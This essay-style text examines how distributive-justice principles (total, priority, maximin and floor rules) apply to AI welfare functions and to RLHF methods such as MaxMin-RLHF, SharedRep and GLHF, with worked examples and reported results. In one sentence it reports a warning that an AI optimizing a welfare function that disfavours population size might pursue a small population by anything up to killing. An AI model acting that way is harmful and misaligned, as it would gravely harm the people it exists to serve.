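Adding up g(w) for everyone makes one curve settle two questions: how much priority the worse off should get, and how much an extra life is worth. Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, describe a welfare function for a powerful AI that gives each question its own parameter. Leaving out time, the risk of extinction and a further utility curve, it is

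V = N^ν × (c₁^μ + c₂^μ + … + c_N^μ)^(1/μ),

where N is the number of people and each c is now one person's consumption. A lower μ (mu) means more aversion to inequality, and a higher ν (nu) gives more weight to population size. They call the case with both at 1 Benthamite, and the case with μ at 1 and ν at 0 Millian. As μ falls without limit and ν stays at 0, the formula approaches maximin.

The formula doesn't fully separate the two questions, because the sum in brackets also depends on how many people there are. If μ is 0.5 and people share a fixed total equally, doubling their number doubles the score even at ν = 0. Dividing the sum by N before taking the power fixes this. If the formula is applied to well-being, the bracket then gives the equally distributed equivalent, with μ = 1 − γ.

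With that change, ν doesn't affect the choice between plans A, B and C, since each has four people. When the choice is between 100 people at 100 and 1,000 people at 20, μ has no effect, since everyone within each group is at the same level, and the larger group is better if ν is above about 0.7.

Separating the parameters also removes the priority view's stronger form of the Repugnant Conclusion. At ν = 1, it takes more than 10,000 people at 1 unit to outweigh the hundred at 100, as on the total view, however averse to inequality we are. At ν = 0.5, it takes more than a million. Only ν = 0 avoids the conclusion altogether, but then one person at 101 counts as better than any number at 100. Growiec and Prettner warn that an AI with this goal would prefer a small population, and might pursue one through anything from birth control to killing.

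This scoring rule gives up separability. With μ at 0.5 and ν at 1, adding a person at 1 unit to the hundred people at 100 lowers the score from 10,000 to about 9,921, but adding the same person to a group already at 1 raises that group's score. The value of creating someone therefore depends on how well off everybody else is, and Parfit used the example of the ancient Egyptians to reject that kind of dependence.

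Whether a principle is applied to consumption or well-being also matters. Maximin applied to consumption would split the 110 units equally between one human and one digital mind, leaving the digital mind ten times as well off. Applied to well-being, it would give the human 100 units.

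## Training one system to serve many people

A developer who has settled on one of these rules still has to get a model to follow it. Most chatbots learn which answers to give through preference-based training, usually some form of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, describe three steps:

1. The developer trains a general language model on good examples of the task, such as helpful replies.
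2. People compare pairs of the model's answers, and the developer trains a second model, the reward model, to predict their choices. It gives each answer a score, the reward.
3. The developer adjusts the first model so that its answers earn higher rewards, with a penalty for moving too far from where it started.

The second step usually relies on the Bradley-Terry formula. If two answers have rewards r₁ and r₂, the probability that a rater picks the first is

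P = 1 / (1 + e^−(r₁ − r₂)).

Equal rewards give an even chance, and a difference of 2.2 gives 90 percent.

### What pooling does

The formula assumes that all raters share the same rewards. Suppose that 90 percent of them always prefer a detailed answer and 10 percent always prefer a short one. Their pooled comparisons look the same as if every rater picked the detailed answer nine times in ten, so the reward model scores that answer 2.2 higher. If the penalty in the third step has a weight of 1 and the original model gave both answers equally often, the trained model gives the detailed answer 90 percent of the time. Halving the weight raises this to almost 99 percent.

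Wojtowicz and colleagues prove a general version of the 90 percent result. Under their assumptions, a model trained on pooled comparisons has the same overall effect as picking a rater at random for each question and following that person's choice. Developers rarely state or defend this rule, which gives each group influence in proportion to its share of the raters, whatever its share of the users.

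The rule also may not maximize total welfare. If the detailed answer is worth 1 unit more to each of 90 people, and the short answer is worth 20 units more to each of the other 10, the short answer gives the larger total. But the comparisons are the same as before, because they record only which answer each person prefers, not by how much. The votes on the three plans likewise didn't depend on how much the fourth person stood to gain.

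Raters who choose less consistently reveal more about their stakes, because under the Bradley-Terry formula people choose more reliably when more depends on the answer. Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, build on a result by Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang about how much welfare this can cost. Suppose each person's utility for an answer is between 0 and 1, and β measures how reliably people choose what they prefer. If each rater makes one comparison and everyone gets the same mix of answers, the best possible mix can provide up to

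(β/2) × (e^β + 1) / (e^β − 1)

times as much welfare as the mix that a method learns, and no method can guarantee a smaller ratio. At β = 1, people with the most at stake pick their preferred answer 73 percent of the time, and the ratio is about 1.08. At β = 4 they do so 98 percent of the time, and the ratio is about 2.1. It keeps growing as β rises, so perfectly reliable raters are the worst case for anyone trying to maximize the total.

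### Four training objectives

Suppose the developer does know how much each group gains from each answer. Let p₁, p₂ and so on be the groups' shares of the users, and let R₁, R₂ and so on be the average rewards that their members get. Apart from the penalty for moving away from the original model, the developer can maximize:

- **the average reward**, p₁R₁ + p₂R₂ + …, on the total view;
- **a sum of adjusted rewards**, p₁g(R₁) + p₂g(R₂) + …, on the priority view;
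- **the smallest of the R's**, under maximin;
- **the average reward, provided that every R is at least f**, under a floor constraint.

Suppose one group has 90 percent of the users and another has 10 percent. The developer can train the model to follow one of three policies, or ways of answering. The first gives the larger group a reward of 10 and the smaller group 0, the second gives them 8 and 4, and the third gives them 5 each.

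| Objective | First policy (10, 0) | Second policy (8, 4) | Third policy (5, 5) | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 9.0 | 7.6 | 5.0 | First |
| Square root as g | 2.85 | 2.75 | 2.24 | First |
| Logarithm as g | Minus infinity | 2.01 | 1.61 | Second |
| Worst group | 0 | 4 | 5 | Third |
| Average with a floor of 4 | Ruled out | 7.6 | 5.0 | Second |

The square root leaves the small group with nothing, because nine times as many people gain from the first policy. The logarithm protects the small group only because the first policy would give it exactly zero. If that policy gave it 1 instead, the policy would score 2.07 under the logarithm and be selected. A floor of 4 would still select the second policy, so it protects the small group more predictably. But if the second policy gave the small group 3.99, the floor would rule it out and select the third, which takes 3 units from each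 member of the large group.

Wojtowicz and colleagues show that maximizing the average subject to floors is equivalent to maximizing a weighted average that gives more weight to people who would otherwise fall below a floor. In the example, the second policy has the highest weighted average if each member of the small group counts between 4.5 and 27 times as much as each member of the large one. Anyone who thinks a weight of 4.5 is too high therefore has the same reason to object to the floor.

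### Maximin and small minorities

Chakraborty and colleagues introduced maximin as an objective for RLHF. Their method trains a separate reward model for each group, then repeatedly finds the group with the lowest average reward and adjusts the language model in that group's favour.

They first measured how badly a single reward model serves a minority. They used GPT-4 to simulate raters from two groups with different tastes, and varied how many came from each. With equal numbers, the reward model predicted 67 percent of the first group's choices and 70 percent of the second's. When the first group was ten times as large as the second, the model predicted 72 percent of the first group's choices but only 42 percent of the second's, which is worse than guessing.

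They then trained versions of Tulu2-7B, an open language model, and had GPT-4 compare each version's answers to 50 prompts with the original model's, judging by each group's tastes. For one pair of groups, the maximin version won 57.5 percent of the comparisons for the first group and 60 percent for the second. A version trained with a single reward on the ten-to-one mixture won 55 and 45 percent. But the raters for the maximin version came equally from both groups, so a fairer comparison is with a single-reward version trained on equal numbers, which won 56 and 52 percent. This reduces the maximin version's advantage for the second group from 15 points to 8.

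Both groups did better under maximin here, so the result is little evidence about cases where one group must lose. The same is true of a smaller experiment, in which GPT-2 wrote film reviews. Four fifths of the simulated raters wanted positive reviews and didn't care about length, and the rest wanted short reviews and didn't care about tone. A short positive review would therefore suit everyone. Training on a single reward produced long positive reviews, while maximin produced short positive ones. This was a clear improvement, but it would count as one under all four objectives.

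Maximin gives a group of any size the same protection, but a small group supplies less data. In *SharedRep-RLHF*, Mukherjee, Bullo and Gündüz (2025) found that MaxMin-RLHF did not come close to treating the groups equally until the minority reached about 20 percent. With fewer raters, it estimates the minority's preferences poorly. Their alternative learns some features of a good answer from everyone and learns only the weights on those features separately for each group.

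They tested both methods on film reviews and school mathematics problems. All the raters liked concise reviews and correct solutions, but the minority also wanted positive reviews and detailed, step-by-step solutions. The table gives the minority's average score.

| Minority's share | Reviews: MaxMin | Reviews: SharedRep | Mathematics: MaxMin | Mathematics: SharedRep |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.590 | 0.687 | 0.239 | 0.310 |
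| 5% | 0.628 | 0.690 | 0.137 | 0.288 |
| 10% | 0.647 | 0.706 | 0.194 | 0.293 |
| 15% | Not reported | Not reported | 0.317 | 0.277 |
| 20% | 0.673 | 0.725 | 0.296 | 0.270 |

Sharing features helped most when the minority was small. On the mathematics problems, MaxMin did better once the minority reached 15 percent, presumably because it then had enough data of its own. A maximin model that used the true rewards scored 0.808 on reviews and 0.415 on mathematics, well above either method. Much of the minority's disadvantage therefore came from errors in estimating what it wanted, which changing the objective cannot remove.

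### Limits on harm

Floors can apply to individuals as well as groups. Wojtowicz and colleagues tested floors on the choices of 2,387 people in the Community Alignment dataset, which records preferences between language models' answers. They estimated each person's preferences and calculated what the best model under each rule would do. They defined zero welfare as what a person would get from a model that picked between two answers at random.

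Maximizing total welfare and pooled training both left some people below zero, meaning that the system served them worse than random choice. A floor removed these harms but lowered average welfare, and higher floors lowered it further. Most of this loss came from protecting a few people whose preferences conflicted sharply with everyone else's. This is a mild version of Widerquist's problem, in which the hardest cases use up what everyone else could have had.

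A developer can always meet a floor of zero, because the random model does, so this floor needs no fallback rule. But zero is a very low standard, and a higher floor may be impossible to meet for everybody. The developer could instead use maximin with the total breaking ties, which means finding the highest floor that everyone can reach and maximizing the total subject to it.

### When personalization avoids the conflict

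So far, we have assumed that everyone receives answers from the same policy. Many chatbots now have some information about their users, and Brodkey and colleagues show how much using it can help. Suppose there are two equally common types of user and two possible answers, and each type values a different answer at 1 and the other at 0. Any single mix of the two answers gives users an average value of 0.5, while giving each type its preferred answer gives everyone 1.

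In the earlier example, a model that recognized each user's group could follow the first policy for the large group and the third for the small one, giving rewards of 10 and 5 respectively. This combined policy beats the other three on every objective except maximin, where it ties with the third.

Brodkey and colleagues' method, GLHF, extends this to overlapping groups, such as women and people who work from home. It trains one model whose answers depend on which groups a user belongs to. They measure success by distortion, which is the welfare a group would get from the best single mix of answers divided by the welfare it actually gets. A distortion of 1 means the group does as well as it would with that mix.

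The main experiment used 3,369 people's ratings of four coffees and defined six groups. Each method was given one simulated comparison from each person. GLHF's distortion for the worst-served group was 1.08 on average. A method that looked for one mix to suit the whole population had a distortion of 1.28, which was worse than the 1.12 from serving the four coffees equally often, without learning anything about preferences. In a second experiment, an AI model playing sixteen different characters rated six answers to the question of why the sky is blue. The distortion was 1.07 for GLHF, 1.36 for the population-wide method and 1.74 for serving the answers equally often, which did badly partly because two of the answers were wrong.

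These results are encouraging, but the guarantee compares each group only with its own best option. A group that likes none of the coffees can have a distortion of 1 and still be badly served. The guarantee doesn't measure whether the group has enough, which matters on a sufficiency view, or how low its own level is, which matters on a priority view.

Personalization also works only when one user's answer doesn't affect anyone else. It can't give two patients the same kidney, or settle whether a model should help one user deceive another. Brodkey and colleagues prove that personalization can't improve the worst-case guarantee if the information a model has about users reveals nothing about their preferences.

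### Whose feedback to collect

A developer can also apply a priority principle when deciding whose opinions to pay for. Human comparisons are expensive, so a developer may have an AI model predict most preferences and ask people only about the rest. The predictions will be less accurate for some people than for others. Ding, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Who Should We Listen to More?*, use a priority function to decide which predictions to replace with human answers. In their formula, a person's level is the accuracy of the training data about that person's preferences, and the developer can give extra weight to a chosen group.

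In tests of the method on simulated users, replacing 20 percent of the predictions with the users' actual choices closed 75 to 86 percent of the gap between a model trained only on predictions and one trained only on actual choices. The best alternative method closed 50 to 59 percent.

This is good evidence for choosing carefully which predictions to check, but not for prioritizing the people whom the data represent worst. With equal weights for everyone, moving from no priority to a curve with γ = 6 improved the data for the worst-represented tenth by at most 0.29 percentage points. Among the trained models, each measure of accuracy for users seen in training varied by at most 0.13 points across four settings.

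Where the scale's zero is set explains part of this. Ding and colleagues add 0.5 to everyone's level before applying the curve. In one collection of users, the average level was initially 0.82 and the lowest tenth averaged 0.77, so even at γ = 6, someone at 0.77 gets only about a quarter more weight than someone at the average.

Giving extra weight to a chosen group had a much larger effect. Doubling the weight of a randomly chosen tenth of users, with no priority for low levels, gave them over a third of the budget. Their data became 9 to 10 points more accurate, while the average and the lowest tenth got worse. Developers who choose such groups are making a distributive decision, even if they train the model on an ordinary objective.

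### What the rewards measure

All four objectives compare rewards between groups, but people's choices between answers don't fully determine those rewards. The Bradley-Terry formula uses only the differences between answers' rewards, so adding 6 to all the small group's rewards leaves the predicted choices unchanged. The three policies are then worth (10, 6), (8, 10) and (5, 11). Maximin switches from the third policy to the second, and a floor of 4 now allows the first. The average still selects the first, because it depends only on the differences between policies' rewards.

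The average, by contrast, depends on the scale of each group's rewards. If the small group's rewards were ten times as large, the policies would be worth (10, 0), (8, 40) and (5, 50), and the average would select the second. A reward model infers this scale from how consistently people choose, so a careless rater with a lot at stake can look the same as a careful rater with little at stake.

Researchers have to adopt some convention to make the numbers comparable. Wojtowicz and colleagues set each person's zero at what they would get from a random choice, and Brodkey and colleagues assume that everyone's utilities lie between 0 and 1. We could also measure each group's reward as a share of the most it could get. By that measure, the second policy looks best for the worst-served group, because it gives both groups 80 percent of their maximum. These conventions are all reasonable, but none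 establishes that two people with the same number are equally well off.

Rewards may not measure well-being. A rich person who dislikes a chatbot's tone may get a lower reward than a poor person who likes it, and maximin would then favour the rich person. MaxMin-RLHF protects the people whom a model serves worst, who aren't necessarily the worst off.

The difference is greater when raters judge decisions about others. Wojtowicz and colleagues also used raters' judgments about who should get a kidney or donated food. A limit on harm calculated from those judgments protects raters from decisions they disagree with, but not the patient who goes without a kidney.

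People can also misreport what they want. If the system maximizes average reward, the small group could get the second policy by claiming ten times its actual rewards. Under maximin, the large group could get the same policy by claiming rewards of 3 from the second and nothing from the third, because the second policy's worst-off group would then appear better off than under any other policy. Maximin gives people a reason to exaggerate how badly a system serves them.

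Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that nobody gains by misreporting when a system settles each question by votes that record only which answer people prefer, and a vote for an answer never makes that answer less likely. Drawing a rater at random is one such method, and pooled training approaches it as raters become perfectly consistent. But these votes don't record how strongly people prefer an answer. If a small group has a great deal at stake and nearly everyone else mildly disagrees, such a method can achieve almost none of the possible total benefit. That pattern didn't arise in their four datasets, where the loss was limited. A developer who expects manipulation could reasonably accept a limited loss, but not where a minority's health or safety depends on the answer.

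### Groups and the people in them

Developers often don't know which groups their users belong to. Chakraborty and colleagues start with several reward models and assign each rater to the one that best predicts their choices. They then retrain each model on the raters assigned to it and repeat the process. With 60 simulated raters in two distinct groups, the method sorted everyone correctly after four rounds. Real users may not divide so neatly, and the developer has to decide how many groups to look for. The method also groups people by similar tastes, and people with similar tastes may not share any disadvantage.

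Even when the groups are well chosen, a group's average can hide members who do badly. Suppose the small group's average of 4 under the second policy comes from half its members getting 8 and half getting nothing. The policy meets the floor for groups, although 5 percent of all users get nothing. A floor on expected well-being has the same weakness. Applying the priority view's g to a group's average also ignores inequality within the group.

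Most theories of distributive justice concern individuals, while most fairness measures in machine learning compare groups. Hertweck, Heitz and Loi (2024), in *What's Distributive Justice Got to Do with It?*, trace much of the confusion about machine-learning fairness to this gap. One common measure, statistical parity, would require a lending system to approve the same proportion of applicants from each group. A system can satisfy such measures by approving fewer people in the better-treated group and no more in the other. Baumann (2025), in *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning*, identifies cases in which constraints meant to improve fairness make some subgroups significantly worse off.

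Hertweck and colleagues propose two checks instead. With a sufficiency rule, a developer would first check how close the system comes to giving every individual enough, and then whether the shortfalls fall mainly on particular groups. The second check adds to the sufficiency view because, if 5 percent of users fall equally far short, Crisp's rule doesn't distinguish between cases where they come from across the population and cases where they all belong to one ethnic minority. The latter may involve discrimination, which is wrong for other reasons.

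They also point out that an inspector can check whether everyone has enough from the results alone. To check maximin, the inspector must also know what other systems the developer could have built, because a low minimum may be the best available. The same is true of the total and priority views. Floors are therefore easier for outsiders to enforce, whatever their philosophical merits.

Labels in this literature are unreliable, so it is safer to check the formula a paper uses. Weidinger and colleagues' use of "prioritarian" is one example. Hertweck and colleagues apply the same word to maximizing a plain sum, which is the total view.

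### Fair systems and a fair society

If every AI system in a country gives as much as possible to the person it serves worst, the worst-off person in the country could still end up with less than under other rules. This can happen even with two systems that affect the same two people, when each person's gains from the two systems add up.

| | Equal option | Unequal option |
|---|---|---|
| First system | (3, 3) | (2, 10) |
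| Second system | (3, 3) | (10, 2) |

Maximin chooses the equal option in each system, which gives each person a total of 6. The unequal options would have given each person 12. In *Rawlsian Algorithmic Fairness and a Missing Aggregation Property of the Difference Principle*, Franke (2024) argues that following the difference principle in each part doesn't guarantee that the whole satisfies it. A reply, *If the Difference Principle Won't Make a Real Difference in Algorithmic Fairness* (2024), also argues that applying the principle locally isn't enough to make a society fair.

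The example depends on the two people taking turns getting the 2. If the first person got it both times, the unequal options would give them 4 and the other person 20, and it would be right to choose 6 each, as maximin does. With 100 such systems, the equal options give each person 300. The unequal options give both people more than that unless one of them gets the 2 in at least 88 of the systems. If a coin flip decided who got the 2 each time, both people's totals would almost certainly be between 450 and 750.

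Real disadvantages are correlated. Someone with a bad credit record can be refused a loan, then a flat, and then a job. The argument therefore shows that local maximin doesn't always raise the minimum for society, but not that it usually lowers it. To find out whether it does, we would have to follow the same people across many systems, which tests of a single model can't do.

Other rules differ in how well they combine when applied to each system separately. If gains add up across systems, choosing the largest total in each one also produces the largest total overall. Under a priority curve with γ = 2, the unequal option ranks higher in both systems, but with γ = 3, the equal option does. A floor of 3 in each system gives the same result as maximin, while a floor of 2 allows the better outcome.

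Rawls largely avoids the problem by applying the difference principle to society's basic structure. The Prindle Institute (2026) lists the parts of that structure as the constitution, the judiciary, property, the economy and the family, and uses this account to question whether algorithms can be fair at all. Gabriel (2022) in effect replies, in *Toward a Theory of Justice for Artificial Intelligence*, that AI increasingly shapes how those institutions work. Where it does, Gabriel argues, AI systems must meet a standard of public justification and support citizens' rights.

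Gabriel's position is more convincing for a system that sets taxes and benefits for a whole country than for one that recommends films. But even that system is only part of the basic structure. Its effects on the worst off also depend on rents, wages and health care, so a developer who applied maximin to it alone could repeat the mistake on a larger scale.

How much this matters depends on whether gains elsewhere can make up for a loss. Other systems cannot compensate someone for a missed cancer or a wrongful conviction, so a floor in the system that makes those decisions is justified whatever happens elsewhere. Taxes and benefits can make up for a financial loss, and they can take account of a person's whole income. A lender's model covers only a small part of that person's life, so giving priority to whoever does worst from its decisions may help people who are doing well in every other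 way.
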